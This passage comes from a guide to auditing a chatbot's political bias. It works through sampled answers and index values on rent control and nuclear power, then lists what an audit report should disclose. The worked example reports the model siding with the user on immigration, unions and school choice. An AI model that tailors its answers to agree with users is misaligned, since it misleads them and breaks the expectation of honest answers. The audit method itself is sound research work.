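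The auditor then picks one prompt at random for each of these two questions and draws 400 new answers to each prompt. On rent control, 212 answers are far left and 188 far right, which gives an index of 0.94 with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1. On nuclear power, the split is 229 to 171, which gives an index of 0.86 with an interval from 0.76 to 0.95.

On immigration, unions and school choice, the model gives the moderate answer on the user's side every time. On the voting age, it always picks the first option. As a last check, the auditor tells the model to answer as a left-winger and then as a right-winger. The model takes the requested side on every question except the voting age, where it still picks the first option.

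The chatbot is not politically neutral, although its average score is. It gives balanced answers on ten questions, takes a fixed extreme position on four (two on each side), and agrees with the user on three. On rent control and nuclear power, people who send the same prompt get opposite extreme answers. The result for the voting age reflects position bias and isn't evidence of a political view. These findings cover multiple-choice answers in English, and the auditor would need to repeat the test with free text before saying what users see in ordinary conversation.

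### What a report must disclose

Readers can check a verdict like this only if the auditor publishes the following:

- the exact model version, the dates, the system prompt, the temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the full text of every prompt, including wordings, option orders, languages and descriptions of the user
- the meaning of both poles for each question, and the number assigned to each answer
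- the requests sent and usable answers received for each prompt, with separate counts of refusals, evasive answers, unreadable answers and technical failures
- the rule for repeating failed requests (Bućan and colleagues, for example, allowed one retry with the identical prompt and never counted a failure as neutral)
- how the answers were scored, with a table of the judge's labels against human ones
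- the version of the index, its order *p*, and whether the auditor computed it per prompt, per question or on pooled answers
- the mean, both indexes, the variance and the gaps between users and orders, with confidence intervals
- the average index that a coin-flipper and a uniform guesser would get with the same number of draws
- the thresholds, when the auditor chose them, and the detection and false-alarm rates with the test cases behind them
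- the number of answers at each point of the scale for every exact prompt
- any change to the plan after the first answers came in
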